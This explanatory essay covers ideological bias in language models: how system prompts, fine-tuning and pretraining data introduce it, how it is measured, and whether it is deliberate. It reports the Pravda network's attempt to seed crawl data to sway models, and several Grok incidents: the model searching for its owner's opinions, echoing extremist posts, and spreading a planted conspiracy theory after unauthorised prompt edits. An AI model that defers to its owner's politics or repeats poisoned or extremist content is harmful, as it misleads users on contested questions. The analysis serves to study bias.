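# Deliberate and Incidental Ideological Bias in AI Systems: System Prompts, Fine-Tuning and Pretraining Data

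## What ideological bias in a language model is, and where it can enter

Ideological bias in a language model is a consistent tendency for its answers to favour one side of a contested political or moral question. A language model, the kind of program that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on, has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Bias can come from that body of text, from the further training that turns the program into a chatbot, or from instructions that a company places before every conversation. It can be deliberate or a by-product of decisions about something else.

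An answer can be slanted even when every fact in it is true, through the order of the facts, the space each one gets and the choice of words. One topic in the test questions from OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is the southern US border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. One answer might open with three paragraphs on drug smuggling and overstretched border towns and then add a line about asylum seekers, while another might open with three paragraphs on deaths in the desert and then add a line about smuggling.

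Each of these answers has a stance, which is a position for or against something, in this case stricter border control. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, sort stances into five grades, from "only pro" through neutral to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. "Capitalism is great!" is "only pro", and a text that grants capitalism both risks and benefits is in the middle. If a user asks for a speech in praise of capitalism, "only pro" is the right result. A stance becomes a bias when it appears consistently in answers to people who did not ask for it and departs from a reference point that the person alleging bias can name.

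People tend to skip that last condition. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists several reference points in use, including the left–right spectrum (American or global), particular parties or candidates, and positions on single social issues. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors looked instead at how slanted the answers seem to users. OpenAI measures against its own published rules. An answer can fail them by dismissing or amplifying the user's view, presenting an opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. The sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate this standard do not get a perfect score themselves.

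*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) measures bias by counting departures from a ranking of countries that it fixes in advance and treats as unbiased. On one of its tests, three of four models placed the United States above its reference rank all seven times, and the fourth did so six times. A different reference ranking would give different counts for the same answers, so two people can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree on whether it is biased.

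### Following one model through its making

Most developers publish little about how they build their models, but ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS released the model Apertus in 2025 with its data, code and intermediate versions. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe each step of building it. The larger version has 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

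Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and training then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. If the training text contains more complaints about landlords than about tenants, the model learns that imbalance along with the grammar.

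Hardly any of the people who wrote the pretraining text had a language model in mind, but the Apertus team did choose its sources and filters. It removed toxic text, personal data, and pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even if an older crawl had already collected those pages. None of these filters is a political rule, but the last one changes the political mix of the text if newspapers of one leaning block crawlers more often than newspapers of the other. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

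All later training is fine-tuning, and developers call the whole series of steps post-training. The Apertus team began with roughly four million example exchanges, each a request with a suitable answer, and trained the model to reproduce the answers. The people who compiled the collections of examples and whoever wrote the answers made the choices at this stage. In some collections, another language model wrote the answers. Only 226 examples came from the Swiss AI Charter, the team's written principles for how its models should behave, while almost 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

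Preference training uses scores instead of examples. Five other models and a partly trained Apertus answered each prompt, a scoring model rated the answers, and training then made Apertus more likely to give the high-scoring ones. For most prompts, the scorer was a reward model trained on 26 million pairs of answers, each with one better and one worse answer.

The team handled contested questions separately. It used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score prompts by how far the answer depends on ideology. For example, a question about the capital of France gets a 0, while one about how society should balance privacy against collective security gets a 3. The sorting matched human labels 73 per cent of the time, and the human labellers were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the items, so some contested questions will have gone to the ordinary reward model. The team classed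 72,698 prompts as controversial and 380,537 as uncontroversial. For the controversial ones, Qwen3-32B was given the full text of the Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9.

The training rule converts these scores into ranks. Let R be the share of ten sample answers from the model itself that a given answer equals or beats. In simplified form, training aims for

new probability = old probability × exp(R/β) ÷ Z

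where β limits how far the model may move from its starting point and Z keeps the probabilities summing to one. If the judge ranks cautious answers about taxation above blunt ones, cautious answers gain by an exponential factor. The old probability stays in the formula, though, and with it whatever pretraining contributed.

The decisive choices at this stage are which model does the scoring and what instructions it gets. Under the Charter, the AI should avoid taking sides too soon and should encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". A revolutionary would call the clause about steady steps a political position, and so would a free-market radical on some issues. The team checked its principles with 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97.3 per cent of those who took a side on an article of the Charter endorsed it. But they judged whole articles, so nobody knows how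 many would have backed the clause about steady steps alone. Wide support in Switzerland is also only one possible reference point.

The last place a slant can enter is the system prompt, which the developer or deployer puts before the user's message and which doesn't change the model's weights. The Apertus team recommends a system prompt that summarises the Charter and includes an added instruction to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. Anyone who runs the model can replace it with a prompt containing the opposite instructions, and the change takes effect in the next conversation.

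| Step | Who makes the choices | What changes | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of the text, site owners who opt out, the team that selects and filters | Weights | The developer; outsiders only if the developer releases the data |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Compilers of the examples and writers of the answers | Weights | The developer; outsiders only if the developer releases the examples |
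| Preference training | Whoever picks the prompts, the scoring model and its instructions | Weights | The developer; outsiders only if the developer releases prompts, scores and scorer |
| System prompt | Developer or deployer | The input only | Whoever runs the model; users only if the operator shows it to them |

How much outsiders can find out depends on the items in the right-hand column. A few other teams are as open as the Swiss one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) accompanies a release of the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of the model, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release. Open-weight models, for which the developer releases the finished weights but says little about the data, are far more common. Some releases also leave out the base model. Alibaba never released the one for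 Qwen3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so nobody outside the company can compare that model before and after post-training. When a chatbot is available only through a website, outsiders have only its answers and whatever the company discloses.

### Three ways to measure a slant

The most tightly controlled method forces a choice between two answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short scenes involving two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, the other country shoots it down, and the two sides dispute whether the intrusion was a navigation error. The question is which country acted more justifiably, A or B. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes anything, so Bladon and Bent could read off the probabilities of the two letters directly and take the difference of their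 natural logarithms:

log-odds = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

The log-odds are 0 when A and B are equally likely. They are +1 when A has 73 per cent and B has 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and roughly +3 when the split is 95 to 5, or about 20 to 1. A negative value means that B is more likely. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chat model averaged +2.91 in China's favour on the English scenes, or about 18 to 1.

A model may also favour the answer labelled "A", whatever that answer is. Suppose its log-odds for France are +2 when France is answer A and −1 when France is answer B. The average, +0.5, is the preference for France, and the remaining 1.5 comes from the preference for the letter. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders for this reason. They also asked which country acted *less* justifiably, and their main results include only the 31 of 79 scenes in which the preferred answer usually flipped, as it should. These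 steps don't help when a model is unlikely to answer with either letter. The base model of Mistral 7B gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent, so its log-odds reflect very little of what it might have written.

Most headlines about left-wing or right-wing chatbots come from testing whether a model agrees with survey statements. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz for people, has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) explains that respondents choose one of four replies, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option, and that a weighted sum of their replies places them on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). Each axis runs from −10 to +10. This method takes little effort and produces scores that are easy to compare.

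It also records opinions that a chatbot might never offer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that a model that would decline the same question from a real user has to pick an option here, and that the pick then counts as a preference. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, repeated the demand for an answer up to five times when a chatbot refused, and most answered after one or two repeats. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds that language models, like people, can tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

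Rating free-text answers avoids forcing a model to pick from set options. Lim and Röttger used the kinds of requests people actually make, such as for a letter to one's boss about some issue, and collected 36,000 answers from each of four models. That was too many to read by hand, so trained annotators labelled 500 answers. They agreed well with each other (0.77 for English and 0.76 for Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lim and Röttger then tried six language models as graders and kept the one that came closest to the human labels, with a score of 0.81 out of 1.

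The grader is now the weak point in measuring bias. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 re-grade 250 prompts that Claude models had already graded for even-handedness. GPT-5 and the Claude graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite and neutral, had not done what the user asked. Whether that counts as bias again depends on the reference point, and here the grading model's judgments determine the answer in thousands of cases.

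Whichever method researchers choose, the result depends on the conditions under which they test the model. When Lim and Röttger switched from English to Chinese, the share of Llama 3.3's answers on China-related issues that were "only pro" rose from 7.0 to 16.7 per cent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a Mistral model strongly favoured the United States on prompts about life expectancy and less clearly on those about culture.

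### How much a Political Compass score can bear

Kamal and colleagues tested how far such conditions move the score. In four small chat models, they varied three generation settings, which control how a model picks words from its probabilities. The best known is temperature, which makes the picks more or less random. They also varied the wording of the instruction in ten ways and fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, such as film reviews and mathematics. This gave 2,693 completed tests.

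Only one generation setting had a significant effect, and only on one model, but wording and fine-tuning did matter. With everything else held constant, the share of answers that fine-tuning changed ranged from 27 per cent for Falcon to 60 per cent for Mistral. Oddly, political content in the training data made no consistent difference. Training on a general chat dataset changed 51 per cent of Llama's answers, while training on political conversations changed 42 per cent. Of the answers that changed after fine-tuning on film reviews, 65 per cent moved left.

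A score from a single prompt wording is therefore one sample from a wide range, and a difference between two models' scores may come from the wording of the instruction. If a model's score changes after fine-tuning on partisan news, researchers cannot attribute the change to partisanship without comparing it with a second copy fine-tuned on neutral text, such as film reviews. It is unclear why neutral text changes the score. Fine-tuning may disrupt how the model handles multiple-choice questions, or it may actually shift the model's political answers, and these data cannot distinguish between the two. The four models were also small and compressed, and the fine-tuning changed few weights, so the percentages may not carry over to large commercial systems.

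*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test. It acknowledges that fixed choices oversimplify political belief, but argues that no other method is practical for millions of responses, and cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. Questionnaires can also disagree. When the Brookings researchers tested Grok, its Political Compass result had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, but a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal", on the left of the quiz's scale.

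Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, suggest how much of the measured bias remains when the method is improved. They worked out the quiz's unpublished scoring rule and found that a respondent who always picks the first option, whatever the proposition, scores +4.36 on the social axis, which is well into the authoritarian range. They therefore tested eight models in 300 set-ups each, varying the language, wording and option order, and averaged the results. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

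Even after averaging, a model that agrees with whatever it is told can still drift towards an edge of the political compass. A model that guesses at random, or always picks the option in the same position, averages out at the exact centre, so it looks moderate. Debevc and colleagues therefore measured the share of individual answers that pointed towards the libertarian left, which would be half for a model answering at random. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the share was about 70 per cent on both axes, a real lean that does not depend on one prompt. For the smallest, it was 50 per cent, so its position near the centre is not evidence of moderate views.

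## What makes a bias deliberate or incidental

A bias is deliberate if someone who shaped the model chose to produce it. It is incidental if it came from decisions people made for other reasons, or from text that nobody selected for its politics. Developers can introduce either kind through the system prompt, the fine-tuning or the pretraining data.

The stage of training at which a bias appears does not establish whether anyone intended it. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study that probes models' political leanings by having them translate recipes, states that prominent models "reflect the ideology of their creators". It then cites Bladon and Bent for the finding that geopolitical bias originates to a significant extent in post-training. The creators' ideology is one possible reason for that, but raters' habits or example answers copied from another company's model could also produce a slant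 in post-training without anyone at the developer wanting it.

Every combination of intention and stage has a real example:

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The Apertus team recommends a prompt that emphasises consensus-building and federalist principles | Researchers trained models on ideologically slanted example answers | The TildeOpen team filtered Russian text by topic to keep out state propaganda |
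| Incidental | A line giving Grok 4's name and maker apparently led it to look up its owner's opinions | Training small chat models on film reviews moved most of the changed answers left | Independent outlets blocked crawlers, which left government-controlled outlets with most of the state-media pages |

The people behind the deliberate examples would mostly reject the word "bias". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) defends its filter by arguing that the Russian state suppresses content that contradicts its official narratives, so Russian web text on certain topics mostly reflects one viewpoint, which a model trained on it would learn. A Russian official would reply that the filter creates the slant. Both would agree that the team made a political selection on purpose, but they would disagree about the reference point for judging bias.

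The slanted example answers come from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that even small amounts of such data shifted the models' positions, and that the effect carried over to other topics. The crawler example comes from Li and colleagues' own audit. Among English web pages from state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to 93 per cent a year later, because editorially independent outlets, a category that includes the BBC, were opting out of crawlers. Nobody set out to change the mix, and the effect on a model may be small, since state media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the crawl.

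xAI's July 2025 change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok is a more famous possible example of deliberate slant. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that users accused the chatbot of a renewed tilt to the right. xAI wrote the instruction on purpose, but it may have wanted the tilt, expected and accepted it, or never thought about it. People use "deliberate" for all three.

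### Aimed at, foreseen or foreseeable

On the narrowest reading, a slant is deliberate only if someone aimed to produce it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. If a company makes its chatbot praise the ruling party to get an operating licence, the slant is deliberate because the praise is the company's means of getting the licence.

A broader definition of deliberate bias also includes slants that the developer foresaw and accepted. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes an argument that would bring much of the industry under this definition. Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the paper argues that these goals carry assumptions that "strongly correlate with left-leaning or liberal principles". It bases this on a comparison of the goals with traits usually associated with the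 left and the right. This conceptual argument can't show how much of any particular model's lean comes from the goals. But a developer who accepts it and still trains for harmlessness expects a lean to the left without aiming for one. Meta would find it hard to deny such foresight, since the paper quotes the company's statement about its latest Llama models that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics.

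The widest reading adds slants that the developer didn't foresee but should have, for instance because an afternoon of testing would have revealed them.

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether it matters if a person intends a harm or only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the distinction with two bomber pilots, one who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will and one who bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that even if the same number of people die, the first pilot acts impermissibly but the second might not. According to the entry, a person who only foresees a harm still needs a good enough reason to cause it and has to try to keep it small. By that standard, a developer who expects a political lean and never looks for a way to reduce it can't excuse it by saying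 that it wasn't the goal.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, has four grades of culpability, a finer scale than deliberate or incidental. A person acts purposely if causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk. Recklessness probably fits AI developers better than knowledge does, since they can rarely be practically certain how a training run will affect a model's politics. The choice of word also matters, because the code equates "intentionally" with "purposely" but normally treats knowledge as enough for "wilfully".

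In *Feeney* (1979), a case about a hiring preference for veterans that disadvantaged women, the US Supreme Court accepted that the disadvantage was foreseeable but held that this did not prove a discriminatory purpose. The decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed a course of action at least partly "because of" its adverse effects, and not merely "in spite of" them. Under this test, if a company trained a chatbot for harmlessness and accepted an ideological lean as a side effect, the bias would not count as deliberate. It would count as deliberate if the company discovered an accidental lean and kept it because it liked the lean, since the test includes reaffirming a course of action.

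Counting every foreseeable slant as deliberate would leave hardly any incidental ones, because researchers have published so many measurements of political lean that a developer can foresee some lean in almost any model. This is a good reason to prefer the narrow reading. However, that reading makes deliberate bias hard to prove and easy to deny, since outsiders rarely see why a company made a decision. It therefore makes sense to record separately what the developer knew and when.

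The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Conservatives looking at a left-leaning chatbot, and progressives looking at a right-leaning one, are therefore likely to think its bias is more deliberate than the evidence supports.

### Whose intention counts

A slant can be deliberate for one of the people who shaped a model and incidental for another. Unless someone specifies otherwise, the developer's intention is the one that matters, because the developer has a say at every stage. But if a campaign group downloads Apertus and runs it with a partisan prompt, the slant was chosen by the group, not by the Swiss team that developed the model. Similarly, a rater who keeps giving high scores to answers that favour trade unions may be trying to steer the model or may simply find those answers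 better argued, and a reward model would learn the same preference in both cases.

Whether a bias is deliberate can depend on whose intent is considered, most clearly when a state plants text and an unsuspecting developer collects it. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly intended to shape the responses" of certain language models. The network's English site has a sitemap that makes its pages easy for crawlers to find. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. If a developer trains on that archive in good faith and the model picks up a pro-Kremlin slant, the slant is deliberate on the network's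 part and incidental on the developer's.

State-produced text can bias a model without the state intending it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training corpora and showed that further pretraining on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. If officials coordinated those articles to persuade human readers, the model's slant is a by-product for the state as well as for the developer.

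The attempt to plant a slant may also fail, or be blamed for a slant that has another cause. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test in April 2025 of four chatbots with 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims. Of 416 answers, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. Nearly all of those references came in reply to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press hadn't covered. The paper concludes that the more likely cause is a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot uses whatever it can find. On this account, the network does intend to plant a slant, but the lack of other coverage explains the chatbots' answers. The test was small, and the chatbots could search the web, so the results are weak evidence of what the models had learned in training. DFRLab couldn't determine this either, because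 most Pravda articles are newer than the training data of the large open model it used.

A developer who was once unsuspecting may later learn of the risk. The American Sunlight Project warned that the network's content was probably flooding training data, DFRLab counted the pages in the archive, and the TildeOpen team built a filter against Russian state propaganda. A company that knows this and still trains on an unfiltered crawl isn't aiming for a pro-Kremlin slant, but it may be reckless in the language of the *Model Penal Code*. The intention of whoever wrote the content also matters in practice, because a propagandist can respond to a filter by moving to new web addresses, while an accidental imbalance in the data doesn't change in response to one.

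### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI presented a new model, Grok 4, in July 2025. On 11 July the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, documented, the model searched the social network X for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, xAI's owner, noting that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

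Willison thought Grok's searches for Musk's views were probably unintended. When he had Grok print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, neither mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all sides. It also contained the line "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison's best guess was that the model, when asked for its own opinion, connected its name to xAI and xAI to its owner, Musk, then searched for his views.

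Two tests supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides. When another user tried the original wording, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Both results fit a search for some record of Grok's views, but a rule to agree with Musk would not predict either.

TechCrunch, which also reproduced the behaviour, was more suspicious, suggesting that Grok 4 "may be designed to consider its founder's personal politics" (quoted in Gizmodo). The printed prompt can't rule this out, because fine-tuning that rewarded agreement with Musk wouldn't appear in it. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fast Company Middle East, noted that xAI had also not published a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

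On 15 July xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but, knowing that xAI had built it, searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI also said that when users asked for Grok's surname, the model, which had none, searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". This second fault makes the explanation more credible, because there too the model looked itself up and reached a result that no company would aim for.

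xAI first tried to correct the tendency through Grok's system prompt. By 13 July, it had added a note that basing the model's preferences on its developers' public statements was not the desired policy, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, it added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison also found an instruction to avoid web searches when a question concerned Grok's own identity or preferences. These instructions counteract the tendency without changing the weights, which explains why xAI also promised a fix to the model.

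The available evidence suggests that the slant towards Musk was incidental, though some of that evidence is xAI's own account. The slant was also easy to foresee, since Willison reproduced it on his first attempt. If xAI had noticed the searches and kept them because it liked the answers, the slant would have become deliberate under the *Feeney* test, even if nobody had changed the model. The quick fix is evidence against this, but public embarrassment would have been reason enough to act. The slant is harder to assign to one stage, because the identity line was in the prompt, but the model had probably learned who owns xAI in pretraining and acquired its habit of searching in later training.

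The direction of a slant is also a poor guide to intention. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025, which its owner is unlikely to have wanted. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study from a year later by the research studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. In that study, Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of nearly 500 election races, relying partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed that some requests to Grok carried additional, invisible instructions. The sources Grok retrieves seem to affect its recommendations a great deal, but whether xAI wanted that result remains unclear.

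### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had complained about pictures that misrepresented the race of historical figures, and critics including Musk called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

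Google's senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the errors the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned the feature to produce a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become more cautious than Google wanted and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had intended neither result. He explains the aim of the tuning but doesn't specify the stage at which it happened, since "tuning" could mean further training or an instruction that the system adds to each request.

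Whether the bias was deliberate depends on which bias a critic has in mind. Google chose to vary the people in its pictures when a request left their ethnicity open, and anyone who regards that as a political slant can fairly call it deliberate. The historical errors are harder to classify, because Google tuned the model to show a range of people and the errors were instances of it doing so. Philosophers discussing double effect call this the problem of closeness: some side effects are so close to what a person does on purpose that calling them unintended seems artificial. One way to test the company's denial is to ask whether its plan would have failed if every historical picture had been accurate. It wouldn't have, because Google could have shown varied football players without inaccurate portraits of kings. The errors were therefore neither the aim nor the means, and Raghavan's account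 is plausible.

They were still foreseeable, because testing a few requests for historical scenes before the launch would have exposed the problem. Knobe's finding suggests that people who already disliked the aim of diversity were the most likely to see its worst results as intentional, which would explain why so many critics did.

### An older classification of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin instead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use.

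Much of what a language model learns in pretraining is pre-existing bias in this sense. DFRLab found a case where a technical constraint had political effects. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media under other names, built many of its web pages so that the text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's bot doesn't run scripts, so it archived these pages empty, without their pro-Chinese material. Grok's searches for Musk come closest to emergent bias, since they depended on a live search tool and on users who asked for the model's own opinion.

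Gemini's errors are harder to classify because each of the three labels partly applies. A concern about society led to a rule that was too general, and the errors became visible only when users asked for historical scenes. The categories describe where a bias comes from, so they are more about the stage at which it arises than about intention. For example, an article that the Pravda network planted for crawlers and a column that a journalist wrote in good faith would both count as pre-existing bias, although only the network was trying to influence a model.

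## Bias written into the system prompt

A developer can try to make a chatbot lean one way politically with a single sentence. *Political Plasticity* (2026), a study of how easily models change their political positions, uses a sentence that gives the model the role of a political consultant who answers from the left or from the right. The researchers add four sample questions on harmless subjects, such as whether to take off one's shoes in a home. They choose the sample answers at random so that the model can learn the format from them without being steered to a side. The left-wing and right-wing runs use the same weights and differ only in the text given to the model.

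An instruction in the system prompt affects every word of the reply because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. The software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens. The model computes probabilities for the next token given that sequence, the software picks a token and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Post-training has also taught the model to treat text in the system prompt as instructions to follow.

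A simplified formula shows what the instruction changes. Suppose the model learned several voices from its training text, such as a progressive columnist's and a conservative one's. Then, adding up over all the voices,

P(reply | prompt, question) = Σ P(voice | prompt, question) × P(reply | voice, question)

The prompt appears only in the first factor, so it changes the weight of each voice, not the voices themselves. Suppose the progressive voice endorses a rent cap 90 per cent of the time and the conservative voice 20 per cent. If the default mix is 70 to 30, the model endorses the cap in 69 per cent of its answers. An instruction that changes the mix to 20 to 80 lowers this to 34 per cent, or from +0.80 to −0.66 in log-odds.

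The formula is a simplification, since real networks don't store a list of voices and a prompt can also supply claims that the model never learned. But it helps explain a finding by Motoki and colleagues, summarised in *MillStone* (2025), that a model told to answer as a Democrat gives largely the same answers as it does with no persona. If the default mix already gives most of the weight to similar voices, asking for one changes little.

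Other text in front of the question can have a similar effect. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 Americans put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. This repetition let the researchers separate the effect of memory from random variation. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer without information about which setting had produced it. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift is small, and the analysis is preliminary. It seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

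A developer can change a system prompt by editing a text file, whereas changing the model's weights requires preparing data and running more training. Deleting an added line undoes the edit just as quickly. But the line precedes every conversation, whatever the subject, and the developer can't choose which of the model's tendencies it will bring out. xAI had this problem repeatedly in 2025.

### Grok's instructions from February to July 2025

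In February 2025, users of X found a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let users read. It told the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone, and that Musk wasn't involved. He also said that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. By his account, the bias was deliberate on the employee's part but not the company's, and one person was able to change a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

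It happened again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the bot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority, in replies to people who had asked about something else. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites examples collected by *Wired* in which users had asked about the renaming of the streaming service HBO Max, cuts to Medicaid and a baseball player's salary. These replies show that a prompt can affect answers on unrelated subjects. The line about South Africa was part of the context even for a question about baseball, and the model used it.

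xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process, according to Neowin. The company didn't name the person responsible. It promised stricter checks and began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The altered prompt itself never appeared there or anywhere else, so nobody outside xAI can rerun it.

xAI itself made the July changes. In June, a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added two lines to the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that the media are biased. The other, which the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact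 quotes, told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Musk's complaint is the best public evidence of why the line about the media exists. He disliked an answer on a politically contested subject and announced a correction, which matched his diagnosis. The resulting shift is therefore hard to see as a side effect of an unrelated aim, although Musk would say that he was removing a slant.

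On 8 July, the bot on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many reports connected this with the new permission to be politically incorrect. xAI instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. According to its explanation, which the Dutch web page *groks instructies* reproduces, the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The Decoder reports that xAI said an outdated instruction had slipped into the prompt through the update and led the bot to mirror the tone and context of those posts.

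xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that the weights hadn't changed. But an instruction to match the tone of extremist posts can only produce fluent antisemitism if the model is able to write it and its training doesn't stop it. Another model might have refused. The cause was the combination of the instruction, the posts and what the model had already learned, and xAI removed the part that it could change within hours.

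The company took the bot offline for a time and withdrew the instructions. On 9 July it replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, and on 11 July it added an instruction not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Reports differ on what happened on 15 July. The Decoder, following *The New York Times*, writes that xAI brought back an earlier prompt with the "politically incorrect" permission, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says the company removed that permission from Grok 4's prompt. Both may be right, because xAI maintained separate prompts for the bot on X and the Grok 4 assistant. After the antisemitic posts, it deleted the permission for Grok 3, but Grok 4's prompt still contained a version that required such claims to be well supported.

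### The New York Times test

In September 2025, *The New York Times* published a test of how these edits had affected the political slant of Grok's answers. Reporters used Grok's API, which lets programmers send requests directly to the model, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Before the questions, they inserted system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This let them recreate versions of the bot that were no longer running, such as those from May or early July.

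It is better for the reporters to replay two prompts on the same model than to compare old posts with new ones, because only the prompt differs. Live answers from before and after 9 July differ in the prompt, the model and the news of the day, so a reader can't tell which of these changed the answers.

Some of Grok's answers changed a great deal. With the prompt of 16 May, it declined to say "without neutral statistics" whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

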